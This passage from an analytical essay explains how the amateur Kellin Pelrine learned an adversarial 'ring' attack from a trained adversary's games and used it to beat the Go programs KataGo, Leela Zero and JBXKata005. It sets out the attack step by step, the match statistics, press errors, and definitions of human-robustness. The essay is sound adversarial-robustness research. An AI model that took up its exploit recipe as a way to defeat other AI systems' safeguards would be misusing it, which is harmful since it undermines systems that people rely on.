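To beat the programs himself, Pelrine had to produce such a ring on a real board, with no computer search to check his moves. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

### What he took from the adversary's games

Pelrine learned the attack by studying records of the adversary's games, and FAR AI reports that he had no other help from a program. Wang and colleagues note that a human attacker, unlike the adversary, has neither the network's output nor many games to learn from.

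A game record shows only the moves, and the adversary plays badly most of the time, so Pelrine had to work out which of its strange moves the attack depended on. In one game that the team's Go expert annotated, the adversary, playing White, is already behind after nine moves. At move 20 it starts to build a small group in one quarter of the board, in a shape called a square four, which players would normally count as dead. Elsewhere it plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and leaves the centre to KataGo. At move 74 it begins to use the supposedly dead stones to help surround KataGo's stones in the upper left.

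Anyone who copied all of this would also copy the mistakes. The dead-looking group matters because the ring forms around it. The low moves near the edge may also help, as the expert suspects that they make KataGo so strong in the centre that it later ignores moves there. The weak opening has no obvious purpose, and a human could skip it.

A person also can't memorise all the variations that might come up. A commenter under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a computer can therefore only teach a player something compressed, which the player has to apply to new positions. Pelrine's games fit this. He built his rings in different parts of the board and against several programs. The KataGo network he beat at 100,000 visits was newer than the one the adversary had trained against. Wu had trained it for a tournament, and FAR AI expects it to be at least as strong.

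Players outside the research group also got the main idea from the published games. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on the forum of the Go server OGS, one player posted a "short instruction" that amounted to surrounding KataGo's ring from both outside and inside. Another noticed that the adversary's dead groups fill space where the ring could otherwise have had liberties.

The group doesn't say how long Pelrine took to learn the strategy. The dates of the paper's first version and the press reports suggest that he had at most three and a half months to learn it and play the games. If his first win came before the end of 2022, he had at most about two months to reach it. Engadget quotes him as saying that the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. He was already a very strong amateur, so he only had to learn the attack.

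### Getting the program to build the ring

The player begins with a small group in an area where the program is strong, so that the program will surround it with a ring of stones. The player must first decide how safe to make this inner group, and *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* recommends giving it just enough room to live. If the inner group has two eyes, the program can never capture it, and the ring can survive only by making two eyes of its own, breaking out, or capturing some of the stones that surround the ring.

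The adversary usually builds only a group that looks dead. That takes fewer moves, but the program can then save its ring by capturing the inner group, which frees liberties and may give the ring an eye. If the inner stones have too few liberties, they will lose the capturing race even if the program starts late. A player in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* suggested giving each dead group a large space of its own, so it takes longer to capture, and leaving the ring no room for small eyes. If the inner group is too close to the player's other stones, it may connect to them, and then no ring can form.

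The program has to close the ring itself, but the player can make the closing move more attractive, for example by threatening to cut the program's stones apart at the gap. If the program plays elsewhere and the gap becomes permanent, the group can no longer form a ring and the network will probably evaluate it correctly. The ring also becomes safe if the program happens to connect it to a living group.

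Players who tried the attack found this stage difficult. The person who wrote the short instruction on OGS admitted that getting KataGo to form a big ring was "another question". An experienced Go player who had watched both the adversary and humans use the attack commented on the LessWrong version of the account by Gleave and colleagues that most humans were far less reliable at setting it up. The commenter explained that programs often rate several moves almost equally, and different programs choose differently among them. A program can therefore spoil the plan by accident, without its evaluation ever showing danger.

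### Surrounding the ring

The stones around the outside can start as a loose net. They have to keep the ring from reaching the program's other groups or open space, but they don't need two eyes. At each turn the player can extend the net or strengthen what is already there. If he only extends it, the program may break through or capture a few stones that hold the net together. But making every link solid gives the program more turns, and one of its ordinary moves may save the ring.

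Pelrine faced this choice in his game against Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. After move 95 he could have connected two of his groups safely, but he played a riskier move that did more to surround Leela Zero's ring. By move 156 he had surrounded it completely. Leela Zero could still have saved the ring by capturing one of the groups around it, but didn't. It resigned at move 199 after losing the ring.

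A human opponent would respond to such a net long before it closed. Pelrine told the Financial Times, Engadget reports, that a person would find the attack quite easy to spot. Engadget describes the player as distracting the program with moves elsewhere, but the original programs needed little distraction. Wu described their behaviour better in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, where he advised players to think of the flaw as a consistent misjudgement, because they can then predict that the program will play as if the ring really were alive.

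Suppose the player fills one of the ring's outside liberties. If the ring were alive, this would threaten nothing, and the program could gain a few points elsewhere. But if the move also threatens to capture ten of the program's other stones, the program has a good reason to reply. The player therefore wants moves that help surround the ring and threaten nothing else. He also has to avoid leaving loose stones whose capture would free the ring, since the program may take them just for the points.

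### A capturing race in small numbers

When the net is complete, the player has to fill the ring's liberties one by one. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* warns that the race may look hopeless if the player counts it at this point, but advises starting anyway.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the ring has seven liberties and the inner group has five. Neither group has an eye, they share no liberties, and each move fills exactly one liberty. The stones of the outer net are safe for now. The table shows the position on the program's turn after the player has made a given number of unanswered moves against the ring.

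| Player's unanswered moves | Ring's liberties | Inner group's liberties | If the program starts to fight now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | It saves the ring |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | It saves the ring |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | It saves the ring by one move |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | It loses the ring |

In the third row, the program moves first and needs five moves to capture the inner group. The player gets four moves in between, which leaves the ring with one liberty. In the last row, four moves are enough to capture the ring before the program can make its fifth. The player began two liberties behind and won the race because he had made three free moves.

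After the third free move, the ring can no longer be saved but still has four liberties. If Wu is right about double counting, the network might count these four as eight and rate the ring as well ahead of an inner group with five. The program could then keep playing elsewhere until the ring had very few liberties left.

Suppose that the net has a weak point, a few stones with only three liberties, and that capturing them would free the ring. The program needs just three moves to capture them, so the player has to bring the ring down to two liberties before the program reacts. That takes five free moves instead of three, and by then the ring is so close to capture that the program may notice the danger with only a little search. The player would do better to spend one move connecting the weak stones to a stronger group, if that gives them at least five liberties. He then needs four free moves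 in all, and the ring is lost while it still has four liberties.

In February 2023, Wu gave similar advice for playing against the newest KataGo network, which had already trained on some rings. He wrote in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that the network had improved mostly in positions close to the final capture, so he advised attackers to make the capture inevitable much earlier.

### Keeping enough of the board

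A player can make the capture and still lose the game. Pelrine lost one of the 15 games on KGS. He captured the ring in that game, but FAR AI notes that JBXKata005 had enough points elsewhere to win. The same thing happened to a player in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, who got a KataGo bot to give up a large group and still lost. The player concluded that the rest of the board needed more attention.

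Under a scoring system that counts both stones and surrounded points, each point that passes from the program to the player changes the margin by two. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the program would win by 70 points if the ring lived. If the capture moves 30 points from the program to the player, the program still wins by 10. If it moves 40, the player wins by 10. The attack therefore needs a large ring, and the player can't simply give away everything else.

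The player has to keep a reasonable share of the board while he builds the ring. Moves on the inner group or the net gain few points if the attack fails, but each move he plays for territory gives the program another chance to disturb the attack. The program tends to play small, slack moves once it is far ahead, so he can often keep his share without a hard fight, as long as he doesn't fall too far behind in the opening.

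### The game against KataGo at 100,000 visits

Wang and colleagues published positions from four of Pelrine's games. In the game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, he played White. By move 36, his 18th, he had an inner group in the upper right, towards the middle of the board. KataGo had not yet surrounded the group completely.

By move 95, KataGo's stones ran most of the way around it. Pelrine had arranged the position so that filling the remaining gap was KataGo's best move. At this stage, KataGo's ability to find good moves helped him get the ring.

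At move 122, White's net surrounded the ring. Pelrine had needed only 27 moves since move 95, counting both sides. But KataGo could still have prevented the capture.

The last published position is from move 210. By then KataGo could not save any of its stones in the upper right, and it resigned. It had taken 44 turns since Pelrine completed the net, searching 100,000 positions on each. The last of these turns came too late to save the ring, but KataGo had plenty of time to react before then.

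### The game with nine handicap stones

With a nine-stone handicap, Black starts with stones in the corners, along the sides and in the centre. Pelrine again played White, this time against JBXKata005.

By move 38 Pelrine was setting up the inner group. Wang and colleagues describe this as slightly harder than usual because the program had the group surrounded from the start. He had less need to get the program to surround it, but he had to find enough room and liberties among the stones already there.

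Pelrine had more trouble with the net. It was complete at move 141 but had numerous defects. JBXKata005 had several ways to win immediately, and could easily have made two eyes inside the net or captured some of its key stones, but it did none of this. By move 227 Pelrine had captured the ring, and the program resigned.

His net at move 122 of the KataGo game seems to have been sounder, although both attacks depended on the program failing to defend. The handicap also gave the program more points elsewhere, so he had an even greater need for a large capture.

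The four games followed a similar timetable.

| Opponent | Inner group or outline of the ring | Ring surrounded | Resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Move 36 | Move 122 | Move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Move 61 | Move 156 | Move 199 |
| JBXKata005, no handicap | Move 41 | Move 133 | Move 237 |
| JBXKata005, nine stones | Move 38 | Move 141 | Move 227 |

Wang and colleagues showed the board at these moves, so a step may have been complete somewhat earlier. Still, Pelrine typically spent about 40 moves starting the ring and another 90 or 100 closing and surrounding it. The nine-stone handicap hardly changed this pace, though it made his position much more fragile.

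### What he copied and what he added

Pelrine took the overall plan from the adversary. Like the adversary, he played moves that would be much too slow against an opponent who understood the position.

The adversary carries out this plan with poor technique. According to the experienced player who commented on the account by Gleave and colleagues, it often blunders several times after reaching a position that it should win. KataGo rarely punishes these blunders, so the adversary still wins eventually and never learns in training to avoid them.

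The commenter saw humans play this stage very differently from the adversary. Once they were winning, they almost always removed every remaining chance of a defence, including chances that the program would probably have missed. Ordinary amateurs learn to do this against human opponents, but the adversary has had little need to, since it only has to guard against the replies that KataGo is likely to play.

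Before the ring is lost, the adversary has the advantage. It has trained against KataGo so much that it has memorised sequences which keep KataGo from getting in the way. The commenter thought this also makes it fragile against other programs. For example, training would favour a plan that an opponent could spoil in ten ways, none of which KataGo tends to choose, over a plan with only three such ways, one of which KataGo sometimes plays. The second plan is likely to work better against an unfamiliar program. When Wang and colleagues ran the adversary unchanged against Leela Zero, it won only 8 of 132 games, although it was also using KataGo's network to predict Leela Zero's moves.

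The commenter was describing human attackers in general, and Pelrine didn't always choose the safest moves. He took a risk at move 95 against Leela Zero, and his net in the nine-stone game had many gaps. He had to judge which risks he could take against a program that rated its ring as safe. Much of the rest was ordinary Go skill, such as counting liberties, keeping groups connected and holding enough territory.

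### How strong a player has to be

The essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* tells readers who want to beat the programs, "You personally probably can't." It estimates from Pelrine's American rating record, with some uncertainty about how to read it, that he was 6 dan when he was active. It compares this to being an international master in chess, meaning an unusually skilled expert but not a professional. Even so, the essay describes the recipe as reliable for anyone with good basic Go skills.

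Weaker players have also won with the strategy. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a player posted a win against a KataGo bot limited to 50 playouts (roughly 50 visits). This is probably the 5-kyu player whose success *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions. With so little search, the bot was probably weaker than the best humans, but a 5-kyu player would still have practically no chance against it in a normal game.

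A single win is weak evidence of how often such a player would succeed, and people who fail are less likely to post their games. The attack can fail even after capturing a large group, as it did for the OGS player. Many players at that level could probably copy one part of the attack but would have trouble doing everything at once.

Strong amateurs had more success. Tony Wang reported in a comment under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that a player on the Chinese video site Bilibili appeared to have repeated the attack against various versions of KataGo, also with a nine-stone handicap. So Pelrine was probably not the only person who could do it with that handicap. Gleave and colleagues mention other enthusiasts who used the attack against the programs Sai and Fine Art.

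In April 2023 the Go teacher Nick Sibicky, a strong amateur, demonstrated the attack in a video. The MetaFilter post *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023) described it as something anyone with a basic understanding of Go should be able to follow. A commenter there added that playing badly isn't enough to produce the ring, and that an attacker has to try hard and play in a very artificial way. Both can be right, because a beginner can understand why the ring dies but needs considerably more skill to get a strong program to build it and then keep it surrounded for a hundred moves.

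Amateur dan-level skill therefore seems enough to use the original attack regularly, while a mid-level club player can succeed at least occasionally against a program with little search. The attack became much harder after KataGo's training included more rings. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that Pelrine needed over 20 attempts to reproduce one later version of the attack.

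## What the match results establish

FAR AI's published page of human games and an appendix to the conference paper by Wang and colleagues together give these results for Pelrine's games that winter.

| Opponent | Setting | Pelrine's result | 95% interval for his win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | KGS server, no handicap | Won 14 of 15 | 68% to 99.8% |
| JBXKata005 | Given 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones | Won at every handicap | Number of games not given |
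| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 | 30% to 93% |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | One published win | Number of attempts not given |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | One published win | Number of attempts not given |

The researchers published the scores without the intervals. These come from the Clopper-Pearson method, which Wang and colleagues use for their matches between programs. For the 15 games, the lower limit is the win rate $p$ at which a player would win 14 or more only 2.5 percent of the time:

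$$15\,p^{14}(1-p) + p^{15} = 0.025$$

This gives a $p$ of about 0.68. The upper limit is the win rate at which he would have only a 2.5 percent chance of losing at least one of the 15 games, so $1-p^{15} = 0.025$ and $p$ is about 0.998.

### Fifteen games and nine games

Luck can't explain either score. Gleave and colleagues think that even the best human players would struggle to win 1 percent of their games against programs like Leela Zero. A player with a 1 percent chance of winning each game would have about a one in 12 billion chance of winning at least six out of nine.

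The results show less clearly how reliably Pelrine wins. His score of 14 out of 15 against JBXKata005 is plausible for a true win rate anywhere from 70 to 99 percent. His results against Leela Zero don't make it certain that he wins more often than he loses.

The amateur did better against JBXKata005 than against Leela Zero, but this could be chance. He lost four of the 24 games, three of them among the nine against Leela Zero. If the four losses had fallen at random, at least three would have been against Leela Zero about 13 percent of the time.

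Pelrine won 14 of the 15 games, and he also captured the ring in the game he lost. If all 14 wins came from captured rings, as FAR AI's description implies, the attack worked in all 15 games. The confidence interval for the capture rate would then be 78 to 100 percent.

These calculations treat every game as an independent trial with the same chance of success. But Pelrine was probably still improving, and he could reuse whatever had worked in an earlier game, so the intervals somewhat understate the real uncertainty.

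### What is missing from the record

FAR AI gives JBXKata005's rank, 9 dan on KGS, but not its visits per move or its thinking time. Wang and colleagues add only that the games were played under the server's standard conditions for humans. The KataGo network that the program used is also unclear. A player in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* guessed that the KataGo programs on KGS had not yet received a network trained on rings.

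Without the number of visits, JBXKata005 can't be placed on Wang and colleagues' scale, on which KataGo passes the best humans at around 128 visits. Its rank doesn't show that it was superhuman either, because a program can be near the top of KGS without being stronger than the best professionals. The research group later put its own transformer-based program on KGS, where it ranked among the top players and beat several KataGo bots. Yet *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, estimates that this program is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

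This gap matters less because JBXKata005 also lost a game in which it received nine handicap stones. Even if it only played as well as a strong professional, a 6-dan amateur could not have won that game by ordinary means.

For the games at 100,000 visits, we know the opponents' settings but not how many games Pelrine played to get his wins. A player whose chance of winning each game is $p$ wins at least once in $n$ games with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. At 1 percent per game, he would need 69 games for an even chance of one win. At 10 percent he would need seven, and at 50 percent a single game would be enough. One published win is compatible with all of these rates. Gleave and colleagues write that Pelrine beat both programs "repeatedly", and FAR AI presents the KataGo game as an example, so he probably won other games, though he may also have lost some.

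The moves of these two games are better evidence than the scores. A program can lose to a weaker player because of one unlucky mistake, but both programs left a surrounded ring undefended, KataGo for 44 turns in a row. Even if each game was the only win in many attempts, the games show that both programs can misjudge a ring at 100,000 visits.

No one has reported a human win at 10 million visits, the highest setting at which the adversary beat KataGo. Pelrine beat KataGo at 100,000 visits, a weaker setting but still far above the estimated human level. A game at 10 million visits would also take a long time. KataGo made about 105 moves in its loss to Pelrine, and at more than an hour per move, it would have needed over four days to play them.

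Leela Zero's strength in the nine-game series is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues checked that it was stronger than the best humans at 40,000 visits, nearly ten times the 4,096 it used in the series. Their check therefore doesn't show that it was superhuman in those games, though it may well have been.

### Three corrections to the press accounts

Like Engadget, Vice and PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* mistakenly name KataGo itself as Pelrine's opponent, rather than the customised JBXKata005. The press accounts in effect combine the score of one match with the opponent of another. Their readers could easily conclude that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the standard KataGo at full strength, which no published result shows.

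Pelrine is a strong amateur. *Game analysis*, another page on the project's website, describes him as an "expert-level (6 dan) human player", which agrees with the estimate from his American rating record. The 5-kyu player who beat a KataGo bot is about ten ranks weaker, so Pelrine would have to give him roughly ten stones in a normal game. Pelrine's results are not evidence for Vice's claim that "even intermediate players could exploit" the flaw, though the claim may be true.

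The claim that the amateur had no computer help applies only to the games, since he had studied the adversary's games beforehand. Vice writes that he won "by using suggestions from another computer program", which readers could easily mistake for advice during play.

Some readers doubted that such a win should count as the human's own. One commenter under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* objected that the strategy came from a program with a large computing budget. The essay's author replied that a chess player who beat Magnus Carlsen by memorising a computer's refutation of one of his openings would still have won the game. The commenter answered that it would be a borderline case if the player had found the weakness by querying a simulation of Carlsen millions of times.

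The games show that a person can learn the attack and carry it out without assistance. This conclusion holds even though another program found the strategy. But the games don't show that Pelrine or anyone else could have found it without that program.

### The person and the adversary against other programs

The adversary had trained only against KataGo. The researchers also ran it, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Of these two, Pelrine is reported to have played only Leela Zero.

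| Opponent | Adversary | Pelrine |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | Not tested | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Leela Zero, 40,000 visits | 8 of 132 (6.1%) | Not tested |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Not tested | One published win |
| ELF OpenGo, 80,000 rollouts (roughly, visits) | 5 of 142 (3.5%) | Not tested |

No row in the table has a result for both. Wang and colleagues chose the adversary's opponents so that their strength would be in little doubt. An earlier and weaker ELF OpenGo model, using 80,000 rollouts, had consistently beaten several of the world's top 30 players. At the settings in the table, both programs also won most of their games against KataGo with 128 visits.

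The intervals for the win rate against Leela Zero are about 3 to 12 percent for the adversary and 30 to 93 percent for Pelrine. The adversary faced deeper search, which may explain some of this difference. But when KataGo's visits rose from 4,096 to a million, the adversary's win rate only fell from 97 to 82 percent. Unless Leela Zero benefits much more from search, a tenfold increase in visits probably explains only a small part of the gap. Pelrine's win at 100,000 visits also suggests that he can cope with more search, though a player with a 6 percent chance of winning each game would have an even chance of at least one win in about eleven games.

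The adversary had another disadvantage against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, because its search used KataGo's network to predict their replies. Tony Wang explained in a comment under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that modelling the two programs correctly would have taken a lot of extra software work, and he wasn't sure it would have helped. David Wu thought the adversary's lack of training against them mattered more, and that an adversary trained against them would probably win consistently. The adversary's low win rates are therefore a poor measure of how safe the two programs are.

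Like the adversary, Pelrine had learned from games against KataGo, but he could adapt when Leela Zero replied differently. The most likely explanation for their different results is that the plan carries over to other programs much better than the adversary's particular moves do. Pelrine is also unlikely to have been secretly following the adversary's moves, since those moves rarely beat Leela Zero.

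Ordinary skill can't explain even the adversary's few wins against these programs. Wang calculated that someone who won 3.5 percent of games against the world's top-ranked player, then rated 3,828, would have a rating of about 3,245, enough for a place among the world's top 250 players. Yet the adversary loses to Wang, who calls himself a weak amateur. It beat the programs by capturing rings. Tseng and colleagues later found a similar result with their transformer-based program, which lost 2.5 percent of its games to the unchanged adversary at 512 visits.

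### Wins by other people

David Wu wrote in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that he had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo in about 2020 or 2021. All of them misjudged rings in the same way as KataGo. He entered the positions by hand, so his tests didn't show that an opponent could bring them about in a game.

The same was true at first of two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt. In his February 2023 comment, Tony Wang cited a Bilibili video in which both misjudged prepared ring positions. He pointed out that this didn't prove anyone could beat them from an empty board. The group was trying to get access to FineArt to test it.

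By the time of the conference version, Wang and colleagues could report that other people had used the attack successfully against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai, another open-source program. Golaxy was not yet on the list. Tseng and colleagues added it in 2024, and they link to one piece of evidence for each program other than KataGo:

- for ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Sai, a game record on the server OGS;
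- for Golaxy, a video on Bilibili;
- for FineArt, a game record from the server Fox.

The evidence is weakest for Golaxy. Wang's earlier comment also relied on a Bilibili video, which showed only test positions. If it is the same video, it proves that Golaxy misjudges rings but not that a person has beaten it from the start of a game.

There is a little more evidence for FineArt. A commenter under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* reported that Chinese and Japanese players had successfully used the attack on it, and a player in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* noticed people using the strategy on Fox, but neither gave a score.

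One game per program is too few to measure how often the attack works. But for a program that hardly ever loses to humans, one win by this method is good evidence that it has the flaw. The programs are not entirely independent. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote Leela Zero, co-wrote the paper on Sai, and Tseng and colleagues assume that the two closed-source Chinese programs follow the same general design as the others.

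The evidence is better for KataGo, because the 5-kyu player and the Bilibili player also beat it. Neither belonged to the research group, so the claim that a human can carry out the attack doesn't rest on Pelrine's games alone. But his 15 games on KGS and nine against Leela Zero are the only series with a published count of both wins and losses.

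## Whether a program that loses this way is superhuman

People who discussed Pelrine's games disagreed on whether to call the programs superhuman. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program isn't superhuman if strong humans can reliably beat it. Others use the word for how a program does against people who play normal Go, and no human comes close to KataGo in those games.

### The argument over the word

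An earlier title of the essay went further and said that Go had been "unsolved". Commenters objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out its result under perfect play, which nobody had done for Go. The author had used the word loosely, as people do when they call chess solved because programs beat everyone at it, but changed the title anyway.

The author had compared Pelrine's wins to beating Magnus Carlsen at chess with computer preparation, but doubts that Carlsen has any weakness a much weaker player could exploit. A computer might find flaws in his play, but only another top grandmaster could use them. This seems right, though nobody can test it, because nobody can play a million games against a frozen copy of Carlsen. Carlsen would also drop an opening after losing with it once or twice. JBXKata005 learned nothing from one game to the next, so part of the difference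 is that the program was frozen.

One newcomer to Go asked whether Pelrine had beaten a weakened KataGo, since it used 100,000 visits, far fewer than the 10 million in the adversary's hardest test. Another commenter replied that KataGo was still strongly superhuman at that setting, except against opponents who know its weakness. Only a few people knew it at first, but within months anyone could learn the attack from a video. On this view, a program can stop being superhuman because its opponents have learned its weakness.

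In Scientific American, KataGo's developer David Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who led the research on the adversary, says in the same article that he wrestled with the question and that his group now says "typically superhuman". These phrases settle most of the dispute over the word. A professional who reviews a normal game with KataGo relies on its average play, while someone who bets on it against any opponent has to worry about the worst case.

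Shin Jinseo's match in July 2026 shows how far ahead of humans KataGo still is in ordinary play. He had two handicap stones and five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. KataGo also had to stop computing while he thought, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. Even so, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that people in the Go world had thought winning even one game would be a good result for him. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits both the handicap and Pelrine's wins without one three years earlier.

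### How the researchers estimated KataGo's strength

The claim that KataGo passes the best humans at about 128 visits rests on Elo ratings. The Elo system gives each player a single number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result. A player whose rating is $D$ points below the opponent's has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. At 400 points below, a player should win about one game in eleven.

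When Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength, the world's top professional had a rating of 3,845. They had no suitable series of games between KataGo and professionals, so they started with a program that had played professionals and used matches between programs to link its rating to KataGo's.

| Program | Reason for the rating | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo, earlier model, 80,000 visits | Won all 20 games against four top-30 professionals; assumed to be 400 points above the best human | 4,245 |
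| ELF OpenGo, final model, 80,000 visits | 150 points stronger than the earlier model | 4,395 |
| KataGo's 2019 network, 80,000 visits | Slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo when both used 1,600 visits | 4,395 |
| KataGo's 2019 network, 1,600 visits | 834 points weaker with less search | 3,561 |
| The KataGo network under attack, no search | Won 27 of 3,200 games against the program in the row above | 2,738 |
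| The same network, 8 visits | 325 points stronger than without search | 3,063 |
| The same network, 512 visits | 1,762 points stronger than without search | 4,500 |

Between 8 and 512 visits, the rating rises by an average of about 240 points each time the number of visits doubles. If the rise is steady, the rating reaches 3,845 at about 77 visits, so 128 leaves some room for error. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for a later and stronger KataGo network at 64 visits.

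The first row of the table is partly an assumption. A perfect score in 20 games is compatible with a true win rate of only 83 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 277 rating points instead of 400. All the ratings in the table would then fall by 123 points, and KataGo would pass the top human at about 110 visits, which is still below 128. However, the 20 games were not all against the best player.

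Errors can also build up along the chain. Wang and colleagues tried to rate DeepMind's AlphaZero at 800 visits in a similar way and got 3,174 when they started from GnuGo. When they started from Pachi, another old program, they got 3,419 or 3,813, depending on how strong they took Pachi to be. These estimates differ by up to 639 points. At 512 visits, KataGo's lead over the best human is 655 points, so even an error of this size would leave it slightly ahead. At 100,000 visits, where Pelrine beat it, the lead should be much larger.

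The researchers also compared KataGo without search to humans on KGS, where it ranked close to some of Europe's top 100 players. They warn that people play less seriously there and sometimes cheat. People can also play a program repeatedly and adapt to it while it stays the same, which Wang and colleagues liken to an adversarial attack. A program's KGS rank therefore reflects some attempts to exploit it, unlike ratings from matches between ordinary programs, which aren't designed to find each other's weaknesses.

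### What a rating would have predicted

Suppose that an amateur is 2,600 points below a program, which is the distance between a player with a rating of 1,900 and KataGo at 512 visits. The amateur's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{2600/400}} = \frac{1}{1+10^{6.5}} \approx 0.00000032$$

or about three wins in ten million games. The chance of winning at least 14 out of 15 is about 1.5 in $10^{90}$. The gap of 2,600 points is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much JBXKata005 searched or exactly where Pelrine belongs on this scale. But at 2,000 points he would still expect only one win in 100,000 games.

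Ratings calculated from the 15 games alone would support the opposite conclusion. A score of 14 out of 15 corresponds to a lead of 458 points, so Pelrine would appear to be much stronger than JBXKata005. But that rating would not predict his results against a professional, or against the program if he didn't use the ring.

### Why one number per player isn't enough

The Elo formula implies that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 5 to 1, A should beat C at 15 to 1. The adversary won 97.3 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which is odds of 36 to 1. If KataGo would beat Tony Wang, the novice on the research team, in 999 of 1,000 games, the adversary should beat him at odds of about 36,000 to 1, but he won both games he played against it.

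Better data or a different formula of the same kind wouldn't help, because the adversary's rating would have to be higher than KataGo's, KataGo's higher than Wang's, and Wang's higher than the adversary's, and no three numbers can satisfy this. In a perfectly symmetrical cycle, where A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, the system does best by giving all three the same rating, which wrongly predicts an even game for every pair.

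Researchers already knew that games can produce such *non-transitive* results. But Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that real games such as Go become more transitive as players get stronger. If so, ratings should be most reliable at KataGo's level. They probably are reliable there for players who, unlike the adversary, are simply trying to play well, which is why they still predict KataGo's ordinary results.

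Game theorists measure a player's worst case by *exploitability*, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain against that player beyond what perfect play would allow. Nobody can calculate it for a game as large as Go, and switching to it wouldn't settle the dispute anyway, because a perfect opponent would beat both KataGo and Shin practically every time. To decide whether a program's worst case is worse than a human's, one has to ask what a human would have done in the same position.

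### When a human could take over

Tseng and colleagues build their definition of *human-robust* on this question. They imagine an all-knowing observer who may interrupt a program at any point and let a human make some of its decisions. The program is human-robust if there is no point where a human of ordinary skill, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally achieve a substantially better outcome than the program would alone.

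The phrase "human of ordinary skill" comes from patent law, where it means someone with normal knowledge of a field who isn't a genius. In Go this could be a competent amateur. The test is harder to pass if it uses professionals or world champions instead.

The observer picks the moment because the human couldn't reasonably do so. To decide during the game when to interrupt, a person would need to predict the program's mistakes or play better than it throughout. But a person who looked back over the finished game to find the moment would also see what went wrong and know how to fix it. So the observer uses hindsight only to choose the timing, and the human has to find the move from the board.

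The improvement has to be consistent because anyone can guess right once. The required success rate can be set as high as one likes. The improvement also has to be intentional. Some beginners hurry to capture stones that are already dead, which may accidentally stop an attack that uses those stones. They lose this protection when they learn that the captures are unnecessary, so Tseng and colleagues don't count it. An early KataGo checkpoint avoided the adversary's attack in much the same way.

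They count an outcome as substantially better only if it is a win instead of a loss. A stricter definition could also count any gain of more than five points.

The definition must also specify a set of opponents. Otherwise, somebody could invent an opponent that beats every program but resigns whenever it notices that it is playing a human, and no program could pass. Tseng and colleagues use opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computing and access to the program's network outputs. The dispute over "superhuman" is largely about which opponents to include. KataGo might come close to passing against people who play normal Go, but the original version clearly fails against opponents who know about the ring.

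### A ring that the program could still save

In Pelrine's nine-stone handicap game against JBXKata005, for example, his stones closed around the program's ring at move 141 but left many gaps. The observer stops the game there and asks an amateur to play the program's next moves, without saying what is wrong.

The amateur sees a large group that can't escape and doesn't have two eyes. Making two eyes or capturing key stones in the surrounding net would still save it. An amateur would do either because the group was in danger, so the improvement would be intentional, and most competent amateurs would probably do the same. With the group safe and nine handicap stones on the board, the program should win the game it lost. JBXKata005 therefore fails the test.

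Nobody has run this experiment with a group of amateurs. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could defend against the attacks in their study almost every time. The defence against the cyclic attacks is to capture the adversary's stones inside the ring, which have few liberties. This is an expert judgement, but it is believable because amateurs practise that kind of move from early on.

However, the interruption itself gives the amateur a hint. Someone asked to take over at move 141 will suspect that something important is happening and look for it, much as people solve Go problems in a book that they would miss in a game. A fair experiment would also include positions where the program was already playing well, so that being asked to take over would not be a hint.

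The observer's choice of moment also matters in the five positions that KataGo misplayed with a billion visits. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win, and an ordinary amateur might not have found the right move there either. But in the game that the team's expert analysed, KataGo had simple ways to save its ring for much of the hundred-odd moves before its last chance. A test limited to last chances would make the program's mistakes seem harder to avoid than they were.

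### A professional's blunder

A tired professional might fill the last liberty of one of his own groups and lose a game he was winning. Almost any amateur asked to play that one move for him would have played elsewhere. Under a literal reading of the definition, the professional isn't human-robust, and hardly anyone else would be either, because everyone has a lapse sooner or later.

To separate a lapse from a lasting blind spot, the definition has to treat "the program on its own" as an average over repeated attempts from the same position. If the professional faced his position a hundred times, he might make the mistake once, so the amateur would hardly improve on the professional's average result. KataGo's network, however, misjudges the ring again and again, and in many positions a new search from the same point would probably lead to another losing move.

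A rating barely reflects a rare blind spot. Suppose a program scores 90 percent against some opponent and then starts to lose every game with a vulnerable large ring. Wu estimates that such rings appear in fewer than one normal game in a thousand, so the program's score falls to 89.91 percent at worst, which lowers its rating by less than two Elo points. But an opponent who can produce the ring on purpose beats the program in nearly every game. The human-robust test reveals the flaw, however rare the ring is in normal play, as long as one of the chosen opponents can produce it.

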